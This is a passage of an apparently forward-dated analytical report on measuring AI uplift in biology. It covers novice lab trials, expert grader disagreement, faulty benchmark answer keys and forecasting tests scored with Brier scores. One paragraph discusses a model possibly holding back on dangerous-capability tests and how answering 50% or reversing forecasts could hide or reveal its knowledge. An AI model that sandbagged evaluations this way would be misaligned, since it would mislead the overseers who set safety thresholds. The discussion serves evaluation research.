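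The advice has since improved. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed participants, and they cope much better with badly worded prompts. The researchers therefore suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. SecureBio has an interest in this conclusion, since it builds tests whose value the trial called into question. But the notebook counts don't depend on anyone's view of tests, and a new trial could check the prediction about newer models.

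The cell-growing results also count against the idea that hand skills are the main barrier. The task depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without a model learned it within eight weeks with no teacher. This fits *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), in which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to treating all unwritten know-how as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

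If that is right, the scarce skill is judgment, which is closer than pipetting to what the Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure. Jia and colleagues also work at SecureBio, and their time estimates come from their own laboratory experience, not from an experiment. The trial supports them on growing cells but provides less evidence about harder techniques, and few novices produced the virus.

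### Correlates of uplift

The step where 31 people went wrong in the cloning task has a definite right answer. Someone could have turned it into a fixed-answer question, such as "Which of these 17 pieces of DNA do you need to make this ring, and how do you join them?", and the models of mid-2025 might well have done badly on it. The trial therefore suggests that models scored high on the existing questions despite a weakness that mattered in practice. It doesn't show that fixed-answer questions are unable to predict practical help.

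SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test questions that predict how much a model helps people. The name comes from vaccine research, where a cheap blood measurement can indicate whether a vaccine protects people. Researchers would read the transcripts of an uplift trial, find the points where a model's advice saved or ruined an attempt, and write test questions about them. They would then check whether models that do better on these questions also give people more help. If so, a few trials could make it possible to test every new model cheaply.

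The wording of such questions would matter, because a novice might write "which of these do I use?" and paste in half of the relevant file. If newer models are more helpful partly because they can handle prompts like that, an expert's carefully phrased questions would not measure that improvement. Researchers could instead use real prompts from the trial transcripts, which contain many of them.

It will be hard to tell whether a set of questions works, because noise makes a real link look weaker than it is. Statisticians express reliability as a number between 0 and 1: the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences. The correlation that researchers observe is then, on average:

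observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the trial)

Suppose that, across many models, the true correlation between test scores and practical help is 0.8. The test has a reliability of 0.9, and the trials, with few participants and fewer successes, have a reliability of 0.5. (These are illustrative figures, not measured ones.) The observed correlation is:

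0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The test would seem to account for 29% of the differences in help when it really accounts for 64%, so researchers might well discard a good test.

A perfectly reliable test would raise the observed correlation only from 0.54 to 0.57. Running the trials with four times as many people would raise the trials' reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.68. Researchers could also get more information from the same people by counting the steps they complete, as Active Site did, instead of recording only whether they finish.

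The number of models limits the evidence even more. With one trial a year and one model per trial, researchers would have five points after five years. A correlation of 0.54 from five points has a 95% range from about −0.65 to 0.96, which includes strong correlations in either direction. Five models from successive years would also be a poor sample because models have been improving at nearly everything, so even scores on a history quiz would probably rise along with practical help.

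Researchers could avoid both problems by comparing steps within one trial. For each of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked, they could write a few questions, score the models that participants used, and see whether participants got more help on the steps where the models scored well. All the data would come from the same models at the same time, so general progress couldn't produce a link between scores and help. Having 22 data points is more useful than having one, even though the steps aren't independent and some leave more room for help than others.

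A convincing answer would require a trial designed for the purpose. Researchers would choose two models of about the same age with clearly different scores on a set of fixed-answer questions, then randomly give participants one model, the other or neither. Before the trial, they would publish the questions and predict the steps on which the higher-scoring model should help more. If people with that model did better on those steps and not on the others, it would be hard to argue that the questions measure only recall or test-taking skill. If the two models helped equally in a trial large enough to show a difference, the critics would have a strong case.

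The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. If 6.6% of people complete the core tasks unaided, a study needs about 320 people per group, or roughly 960 for three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Using easier tasks or counting completed steps would reduce that number. Testing the models on questions takes little effort by comparison, so researchers could score both models on each question with options, without options and as part of a longer plan, and see which format best predicts what people achieve.

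## How reliable are expert graders, and where does their judgment run out?

When a person grades a full plan, the score can be wrong in two ways. Two experts may disagree, or both may misjudge the plan because neither can see that it is better than anything they would have written. Evaluators can detect disagreement by having a second expert grade the same plan. A shared blind spot is harder to find because other experts with the same training will probably have it too.

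### When experts disagree

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagreed when scoring material from a hazard assessment. The assessment tested how well models resist pressure to give hazardous help in biology and chemistry, and how usable their answers are when they comply. Three experts in chemical and biological safety separately scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without knowing which model had produced them.

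| Average score out of 100 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: how firmly the model held out | 62.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| Answers: how much practical help they gave | 46.1 | 43.7 | 36.3 |

The third expert was consistently stricter, scored in steps of five, and never used the top of the scale for the answers. If a developer had set its alarm threshold at an average of 40 points for practical help, two of the experts' scores would have reached it, but the third's would not.

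The three experts still ranked the items in much the same order. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. When Jin and colleagues stretched the strict expert's scores for the answers to cover the full scale, the ICC for the answers also rose to 0.91, so more than a third of the disagreement about the answers came from how one expert used the scale.

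An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on how much the graded items vary in quality, as well as on the graders' errors. Suppose the true quality of a set of plans has a standard deviation of 25 points and the graders' errors have a standard deviation of 8. The ICC is 25²/(25² + 8²), or 0.91. If the same graders then score only strong plans, whose quality has a standard deviation of 8 points, the ICC falls to 0.50, even though their errors are no larger. Experts may therefore have a high ICC on a mixed set of plans but a low one on the best plans from the newest models.

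*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found much less agreement on research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also gives a much higher estimate of human agreement, 77%, but this is for 92 selected pairs. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussing them with a colleague.

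Agreement gives a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each of two researchers independently picks it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement A is:

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 53% implies that each researcher picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, and a rate of 77% implies about 87%. These estimates are too high if the researchers share a mistaken preference, because they would then agree more often without being right more often.

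Scientists also disagree when they review each other's work. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation in ratings came from something other than the manuscripts. Studies that reported kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.17. These averages may be too high, since small studies reported more agreement than large ones, probably because journals rarely publish small studies that find little agreement. Giving the large studies more weight lowers the average ICC to 0.23.

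Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found that stable habits of individual reviewers, such as harshness, explained only 3.1% of the disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to the application or unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The strict expert in FUSE may therefore be unusual, or may stand out because there were only three experts.

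Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
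| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Graders who disagree because one has misread something have made an error, but the two largest causes of disagreement are differences of opinion that can be useful to an evaluator. Bornmann and colleagues point out that a generalist and a specialist will agree less than two similar reviewers, yet may judge better together because they notice different things. High agreement can mean that a panel is too uniform.

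### When the answer is better than the expert

Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026, argues that expert judgment will stop working as a standard once a model outperforms the best scientists. They would no longer be able to supply the correct answers for its tests, and the tests could not measure further improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise expects that people will be unable to evaluate advanced systems on some high-stakes tasks.

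Donoughe adds that SecureBio has found that scientists tend to overestimate their ability, how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. Donoughe gives no figures, but the virologists' score of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties is consistent with this. Overconfidence makes the grading ceiling more dangerous, because an expert who doesn't realize that a plan is beyond them may give it a low score instead of declining to score it.

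The opposing argument is that graders can judge work they couldn't produce themselves, because checking is often easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, someone writing a plan has to choose among thousands of possible routes, while the grader examines only one and can take time, look things up and use software.

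Donoughe accepts this for mathematical proofs and for predictions that an experiment can test, however hard they were to produce. Donoughe makes an exception for new ideas, judgments, research directions and theories, because their value may take years to become clear, and considers these the most consequential part of science.

The argument also works better for rejecting plans than for approving them, because a plan with one real fatal flaw will fail as written, but a grader who finds no fatal flaw may have missed one. Weak graders can therefore make a model look too dangerous by overlooking flaws, or not dangerous enough by mistaking a clever step for a flaw. In a hazard assessment, underestimating the danger is usually the worse mistake.

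### What a weaker grader can still judge

How well a grader can assess the work of a more expert author depends on the kind of judgment required. Graders are most reliable at finding fatal errors, as long as they know what to look for. For example, a teaching assistant who couldn't have planned a student's cloning experiment can still paste the gene's sequence into a free program and check whether either of the chosen enzymes cuts it.

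Experts can agree almost perfectly on narrow questions. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks. Two experts checked 400 answers for specific points, such as whether the model had identified the source of the danger, and their kappa was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every point. This is evidence that narrow questions reduce disagreement, but not that they let experts grade harder answers, because nothing suggests that these answers were too hard for the experts to judge.

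Experts agree much less about how serious a flaw is. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score short summaries of imaginary grant proposals. The summaries listed each proposal's weaknesses, so reviewers didn't have to find them. 55% of the reviewers gave the same overall score to a proposal with no weaknesses, but only 30% did when the method was risky, and the ICC across all the scores fell from 0.61 to 0.28. Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again. Consistency with their own earlier scores averaged 0.52 for the flawless proposal and between 0.31 and 0.47 for the flawed ones. Counting critical failures also requires judging how serious a flaw is, so evaluators should ask graders to explain why an error would stop the plan.

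A weaker grader can rank two plans when one has a visible flaw, such as a missing antibiotic. If both plans are sound, the grader has to guess and may well choose the more conventional one.

The researchers in the TASTE study also did better when the difference was large. In the larger of two comparisons, agreement rose from 64% to 79% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Plans from successive models may often differ by less than that.

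Poor ranking by experts can also make human and AI work look equally good. In a side experiment, researchers preferred paraphrased human proposals to AI-written ones about half the time, but they agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the tie mostly to noise. An evaluator who looked only at the preferences might have concluded that the model wrote proposals as well as people do.

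A weaker grader can reject a plan as unfeasible by naming a step that won't work, but can't reliably approve a plan, because approval requires being right about every step, including how the materials will behave. This is hard even for equals, as nearly a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE were about expectations of this type. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents choose experiments, notes that people's judgments of research ideas can change once someone carries them out. The low feasibility scores in Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 exercise are therefore most convincing where graders could identify the step that would fail.

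Novelty is the hardest of these judgments for a weaker grader. The experts in FUSE agreed least on innovation, or how far an answer went beyond public information, with average scores of 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. If Jin and colleagues list the experts in the same order throughout, the expert who scored innovation most generously was the strictest overall. A grader with a good library can check whether an idea has been published, but that doesn't show whether a new idea is good.

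*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that scientists published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which was which gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign that the ideas were weaker, not that scientists had overlooked them. That is the more likely explanation for most of them, but experts who undervalue unfamiliar ideas would give the same low ratings. Hiding the authorship can't rule this out, because experts would still see that the ideas were unfamiliar.

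This weakens one of the more reassuring findings about current models, that they have trouble producing new ideas. The experts who reported it to Anthropic and OpenAI were probably right about most of what they saw, but they relied on the kind of judgment most likely to fail first as models improve.

### More graders

Adding graders is the best-understood remedy for disagreement. If one grader's scores have a reliability of r, and graders make independent errors, the average of n graders has a reliability of:

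R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a single grader's reliability were 0.34, the peer-review average, three graders together would reach 0.61. Anthropic had three graders for chemistry. A reliability of 0.75 is a common standard for good agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that grant panels would need 6 to 15 reviewers to reach it, given the single-reviewer values of 0.17 to 0.37 in earlier studies.

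Fewer graders may be needed if they are chosen well. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which a few highly expert readers each judged every grant proposal in their subfield. With about four readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the researchers reached 0.88. This arrangement would also suit hazard assessments, because a strict grader who scores every model's plans does not distort the comparison between models.

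None of this helps when graders tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each grader picks the better of two plans only 40% of the time, because that plan's best step looks like an error. If three such graders judge independently, a majority will pick the better plan only 35% of the time, which is worse than one grader alone.

Discussing ratings can do more than averaging them, at least when one grader has noticed something the others missed. Three reviewers for *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* separately rated the strength of studies of pandemic policies and hardly agreed (0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance). After discussion, their joint rating matched the lowest individual rating in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six, probably because a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out.

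The reviewers may also have deferred to whoever was harshest. In a hazard assessment, that would lower the scores of good plans and make the model look safer than it is. A grader who claims to have found a fatal flaw should therefore have to demonstrate it to the other graders.

The evidence from TASTE on whether discussion improves expert judgment is mixed. Among researchers who felt strongly confident, agreement with colleagues outside their discussion was 59% before talking and 68% after. Averaging the two discussion partners' scores instead gave 57%. But across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Discussion may have improved some judgments, or mainly helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were sound.

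McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people graded each answer, how they settled disagreements, and how closely they agreed. They warn that a majority vote can suppress a justified objection, and that leaving the decision to one senior expert gives that person too much influence. For critical failures, an evaluator could publish the minority's objections alongside the score.

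### Blind scoring and pairwise comparison

Blind scoring, in which graders don't know who or what produced an answer, is meant to prevent bias, but there is little evidence that it increases agreement. Bornmann and colleagues found no link between the type of blinding and how much reviewers agreed, though only three of their 44 results came from journals that hid the authors' names. Reviewers can also guess the author of about a quarter to a third of manuscripts.

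Hiding the source is still worthwhile when graders might expect a machine to be unoriginal, or a new model to be better than the last. It can also work in practice, as when Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round and nobody identified them as such. One came last and the other 37th out of 74.

In a pairwise comparison, graders say which of two plans is better instead of giving each a score. This should remove differences in strictness, since a grader who would have scored the plans 80 and 70 makes the same choice as one who would have scored them 60 and 50. Baig and colleagues report that in TASTE, estimated agreement on the selected pairs was 77% when the two proposals' scores could come from different people and 83% when one person had scored both, though only 50 of the 92 pairs allowed the same-person comparison. The difference could easily be chance,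 and in both cases the researchers doing the grading had scored proposals rather than choosing directly between them.

A ranking alone can't show whether a model has reached a dangerous level, because the better of two plans may still be useless. Evaluators could address this by asking graders whether the model's plan is better than one the evaluators have already placed at their danger threshold, if the graders can judge plans at that level.

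### More time and better references

Giving graders more time would probably reduce some disagreements. Researchers in the TASTE study had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work caused 32% of their disagreements, and they might have resolved many of those with an extra hour. The extra time would have helped less with the 44% that came from different expectations and priorities.

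There is little direct evidence on whether graders judge more reliably when they have more time. Hesselberg and colleagues found that Norwegian reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed slightly less than other panel members, but the roles were not randomly assigned and differed in more than time. A better test would randomly assign graders to spend either ten minutes or two hours on the same plans, some containing known errors, and count the errors each group found.

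References such as a sound plan, a set of relevant papers or the result of a similar experiment give graders something to compare an answer with. Reviewers for *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose between courses of action, knew how the choices had turned out when they judged them. They supported the option that the test counted as better in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference. Knowing the outcomes may have raised this agreement, because people tend to find reasons for a result they already know. Evaluators could measure this effect by giving some graders a false outcome and counting how many supported the option it favored.

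A reference answer can also lower the grading ceiling if graders treat it as the only right answer. If the model plan calls for cutting and joining the DNA by hand, the teaching assistant may mark down a student who sensibly orders the finished ring from a company. Using several references with different approaches would reduce this problem, and graders should be free to credit an approach that isn't in any of them.

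## Can fixed-answer questions be set above expert level?

When experts write the answer key, their knowledge limits what a fixed-answer test can measure. The scoring program compares the model's letter with the key and makes no judgment about quality, so it can't overlook good work as a tired or less capable grader can. But the question writer still has to know the right answer. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point.

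Suppose a question asks how long the cloning student should leave the gene and the ring with the joining enzyme. The question's writer follows an old laboratory manual and sets the answer as "overnight in the cold". A model might answer "ten minutes on the bench", which is enough with many enzymes now on sale. Someone grading a full plan could look up the enzyme, but the program that checks fixed answers will mark this one wrong for every model that gives it until somebody corrects the key.

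If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every right answer scores 90%. This hardly matters for a weak model, since one that knows half the answers scores about 45% instead of 50%. Near the top, wrong keys can reverse a ranking. Take 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong keys. Model A knows all the right answers, while Model B knows fewer but shares the writers' mistakes:

| | Credit on 90 sound questions | Credit on 10 faulty questions | Score | Answers that are really right |
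|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Model B | 85 | 10 | 95% | 85% |

An evaluator would conclude that B is the more capable model.

Multiple-response questions are more prone to this problem because one wrong judgment makes the whole answer key wrong. If a writer misjudges 2% of statements, about 10% of five-statement questions (1 − 0.98⁵) and 18% of ten-statement questions will have a faulty key.

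A group of experts, such as 68 virologists, can still write a test that none of them would do well on, because only a few people need to know the answer to each question. World Class Biology goes further by collecting rare knowledge. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding refusals, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model scored about the same on a new version that is harder to beat with shortcuts, which suggests that its lead doesn't come from clues in the wording.

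A score of 61% on five-statement questions corresponds to agreeing with the answer key on about 91% of individual statements. If the key were wrong on 2% of statements, those errors would account for about a fifth of the disagreements. So a better model could still score higher on this test. But experts cannot write questions about things that nobody in their field knows, even if they pool their knowledge.

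### Audits of answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built together. Later that year FutureHouse, the group behind LAB-Bench, audited the text-only biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. It found that published research directly conflicted with about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. If all of those answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 71% on the audited questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes part of the problem to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

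An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, because the paper may be wrong. Scale AI ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. The rate rose to 25% when it counted a question as disputed if even one expert disagreed. The rule for settling disagreements could therefore explain most of the gap between 18% and 29%. Even at 18%, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on nearly one in five.

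One argument over these questions, about what predatory insects called snakeflies eat, shows how hard an answer key can be to check. One side ruled out several New Zealand species as food because nobody had ever found a snakefly there. But according to a standard encyclopedia of insects, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand about a century ago, though the insects failed to establish themselves. An auditor who checked only one source could have confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

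FutureHouse blamed the incentives under which the questions were written. Selecting for difficulty can produce this result even when every writer is careful. A common way to make a test hard is to throw out the questions that current models get right, as OpenAI did for FrontierScience. A question with a wrong key nearly always survives, because good models give the right answer and the program marks it wrong. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models miss all 50:

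| Share of sound questions that models get right | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share of the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | About 48 | 50 | 51% |

The writers are equally careful in all three rows, but as models approach the writers' level, the same filter turns a decent collection of questions into one that is half wrong. This method could produce a test that was hard for models in 2024 with tolerable losses, but a test meant to be hard for models in late 2026 would need a thorough check of every surviving question.

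FutureHouse responded to its audit by releasing a smaller, vetted set of questions. Vetting against published research makes the test more trustworthy by removing errors. But it also removes any question whose answer is correct but not yet supported by the literature, which ties the test more closely to what the field already believes.

Strong models can help find wrong answers in the answer key. If models from several companies agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should review that question. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the models agree with the key. Otherwise the evaluator would correct only the errors that lower the models' scores, and miss those where the models make the same mistake as the question writer.

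### Keys that don't rest on opinion

A question writer can get the answer to a question without being good at the task it tests. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product, though finding those factors may be far harder than multiplying them. A mathematical proof can also establish an answer regardless of what experts previously thought.

However, a test can still be too easy even if its answer key doesn't depend on opinion. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. With so few errors left, the test can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a better mathematician. That would require harder problems whose answers someone knows or can check.

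Programs that check answers have faults too. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, overestimated the code's correctness by about 31% because its checks left out unusual inputs. OSWorld, a test of computer use, underestimated performance on browser tasks by 28% because websites changed after its release and its checks stopped working on them. The problem is more basic in biology, because software that predicts whether a protein will work is itself only a model of the cell.

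An experiment supplies an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the cell. Donoughe thinks biology is especially suited to tests that ask for predictions of experimental results, because living things are complex enough to provide an endless supply of them. SecureBio is putting considerable effort into such tests, and Donoughe calls the early signs promising.

The experiment can come before or after the model's answer. If it comes before, the result is an ordinary answer key that evaluators can reuse for each new model. If the model designs something new, a laboratory has to make and test that design afterward. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, models designed proteins, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding to five targets. Nobody had to judge the designs by how clever they looked. But this method requires new laboratory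 work for every new model, and no responsible evaluator could make and test a hazardous design.

### Forecasting unpublished experiments

Published results make poor answer keys because a model may have read them. The system card passages that Turner reproduces describe a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 results that were not yet public. They came from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then gives the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI calls the test exploratory and wants to know whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test.

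The student with the glowing bacteria could contribute a question of this sort. The hypothesis might be that a new version of the fluorescent protein glows more brightly in bacteria grown at 30°C than at 37°C. The student has measured this and told nobody, so a model can't look up the result. If the model gives the hypothesis an 80% chance of being true, that answer is scored against the measurement, even if an expert finds the model's reasoning odd.

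Evaluators usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, because 0.5² is 0.25. The rule rewards honesty, as a hypothesis with a true 80% chance of support shows:

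| Forecast | Score if supported | Score if not supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is a penalty for giving a probability other than the true one, and it is zero only when p equals q.

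A model that wanted to hide its knowledge could answer 50% every time and look ignorant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model's results fell slightly on the tests for OpenAI's High biological level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level, and wonders whether it was holding back. Forecasts do at least expose a clumsy attempt, such as reversing the answers. A model that believes 80% and answers 20% would average 0.52 if its belief is right, while someone who knew nothing and picked 20% or 80% at random would average only 0.34. A score of 0.52 over many questions would therefore suggest that the model knew the answers and was reversing them.

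### What 21 results can establish

Suppose a model puts the higher probability on the actual outcome in 15 of 21 cases, or 71%. (This is an illustration, not OpenAI's result.) The standard error is:

√(0.71 × 0.29/21) ≈ 0.10

Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 52% to 91%, so the model could be barely better than chance or better than any scientist. Coin flips would get 15 or more of the 21 right about 4% of the time. The true standard error is probably larger, because the 21 results came from only seven academics. If results from the same academic had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be nearly 12 percentage points.

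Probabilities provide more information than right-or-wrong calls, but 21 results are still too few. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for or against each hypothesis and is right 80% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.05 on 21 results. On average, it beats someone who always answers 50% by 0.09, which is less than two standard errors, so the test would often fail to distinguish a good forecaster from someone who always answers 50%. An 80% chance of detecting that lead would require roughly 56 results.

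Beating 50% may not mean much. Scientists tend to test hypotheses they believe in, so more than half of the results may be positive. If 15 of the 21 experiments supported their hypotheses, a model that always answered "yes" would get 15 right without knowing anything about the experiments. A model that gave a probability of 71% every time would earn a Brier score of 0.20. The proper baseline is the score a model could get by knowing only how often such hypotheses succeed. An evaluator can make the comparison easier by choosing equal numbers of positive and negative results.

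The evaluator also needs human forecasts for comparison. A 71% success rate would be alarming if specialists managed 55% and unremarkable if they managed 85%. The academics who ran the experiments already know the outcomes, so OpenAI would need forecasts from colleagues in the same narrow fields who don't. The main advantage of an answer key based on experiments over one written by an expert is that it can show a model beating every specialist, even if nobody understands how the model did it.

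Experiments can also produce a wrong answer key, for example because a sample was contaminated or a tube mislabelled. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score only 90%. But a laboratory can repeat an experiment, and taking the majority result of three independent runs lowers a 10% error rate to about 3%. Asking three experts wouldn't correct an error if all three had learned the same wrong fact.

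Adding results is slow and expensive. To bring the error on a 71% score down from 10 points to 3, OpenAI would need about 227 results, which would take about 76 academics contributing three each. The questions are also usable only for a limited time, because the academics will want to publish their results, and the answers may then be in the training data of later models. A developer could collect new results every few months, but it would then be comparing models on different questions unless it ran both the old and new models on each new batch.

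### Scoring a new method on hidden data

EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory test in the passages Turner quotes, gets around the shortage of results by using large datasets. The model has to develop and program a new prediction method in computational biology. The tasks cover enzyme function, the properties of molecules, protein stability, gene regulation, and which bacteria a phage can infect. OpenAI measures how well the method predicts held-back results and grades the method's novelty separately.

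A harmless task of this kind might start with brightness measurements for 1,000 versions of the student's fluorescent protein. The model sees 800 of them and writes a program that predicts brightness from the protein's sequence. The evaluator then tests the program on the other 200. Two hundred hidden results give a fairly precise accuracy score, which can rise past what any human method has achieved until measurement noise prevents further improvement. But the evaluator has to limit the number of submissions, because a model that could try hundreds of programs against the same 200 results would eventually find one that fits them by luck.

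OpenAI's reason for the test is that scientific creativity could open routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and so nobody can write questions about. OpenAI treats a method that is both accurate and new as a useful sign of that creativity. Experts tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas, and measuring accuracy on hidden data helps with this because they can't easily dismiss a strange method that predicts better than the standard ones.

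The novelty grade still needs a judge, human or machine, so it is still limited by that judge's ability. Keeping the novelty and accuracy scores separate prevents a bad novelty grade from affecting the accuracy score. Averaging them would be a mistake, because an ordinary method that predicts well could then get the same score as an original one that predicts nothing.

### Questions that have no answer yet

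Donoughe concedes that experiments can't quickly settle the value of a new idea or research direction. If a model advises the student to switch from fluorescent proteins to another topic, no experiment can show by next month whether the advice was good. Even ten years later, nobody will know how the other choice would have turned out.

Evaluators can turn some judgments into predictions by breaking them down. "Which of these five projects should the student choose?" has no answer key, but "Which of these five produced a measurable effect within six months?" has one if somebody has tried all five. The second question doesn't test whether the model can suggest a sixth project. EUREKA-Bench tests part of this ability, because the model has to come up with its own method, but only for problems where a single number defines success.

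Predicting results is also only part of designing anything, harmful or not. A designer must come up with candidates, choose among them, make them and notice when something has gone wrong. Good predictions mainly reduce the number of attempts. Suppose 1 in 100 new versions of the fluorescent protein is brighter than the original, and a model correctly sorts 80% of both the bright and the dull versions. Among 1,000 candidates, it would label as bright 8 of the 10 bright versions and 198 of the 990 dull ones. The student would then make about 26 proteins for each success instead of 100.

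That is a large saving for a laboratory that can make 26 proteins, but it doesn't help a person who can't make one. A forecasting test is therefore much better evidence of how much a model helps people who are already competent than of how much it helps novices, who in the Active Site trial mostly failed at earlier and simpler steps.

### From harmless predictions to hazardous ones

Evaluators must not run the experiments that would show whether a model can predict hazardous biology, so they have to assume that its ability on harmless biology carries over. This assumption is defensible. Proteins fold and genes switch on according to the same chemistry in harmless and dangerous microbes, so there is no obvious reason why a model that has learned to reason about harmless microbes would fail on dangerous ones.

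There are also reasons to doubt that scores on harmless tasks predict ability on hazardous ones. Developers may remove hazardous material from the training data, which could leave a model weaker on hazardous tasks than its harmless scores suggest. Harmless forecasting tasks also often concern one molecule in a dish, whereas the harm an organism does depends on how it behaves in a body and in a population, where there is far less data to learn from. A model that predicts protein stability very well could still predict that behavior poorly.

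SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra weakly suggest that scores on harmless and dangerous topics can move in opposite directions. Compared with earlier models, the model did modestly better on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers everyday methods. A developer that had looked only at the harmless test would have wrongly inferred that the model had also got worse on pathogens. But the tests have only 100 and 200 questions, too few for small changes to mean much, and they measure knowledge, not forecasting.

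OpenAI has moved its forecasting tasks somewhat closer to the hazard. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists tests on a human protein called SHP2, on the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and on how coronaviruses enter cells. Evaluators can ask about sensitive biology without repeating the experiments when measurements already exist, but using published data brings back the risk that the model has seen the answers.

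Evaluators could also measure how well forecasting ability carries over between harmless fields. EUREKA-Bench covers five, so OpenAI could take several models of about the same age and check whether their accuracy in four fields predicts their accuracy in the fifth. If it does, even for the field least like the others, accuracy in harmless fields seems more likely to predict accuracy in hazardous biology. If a model's rank changes from one harmless field to the next, its scores there are a poor guide to a field where nobody can check its forecasts.

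## Do the checked steps add up to the whole?

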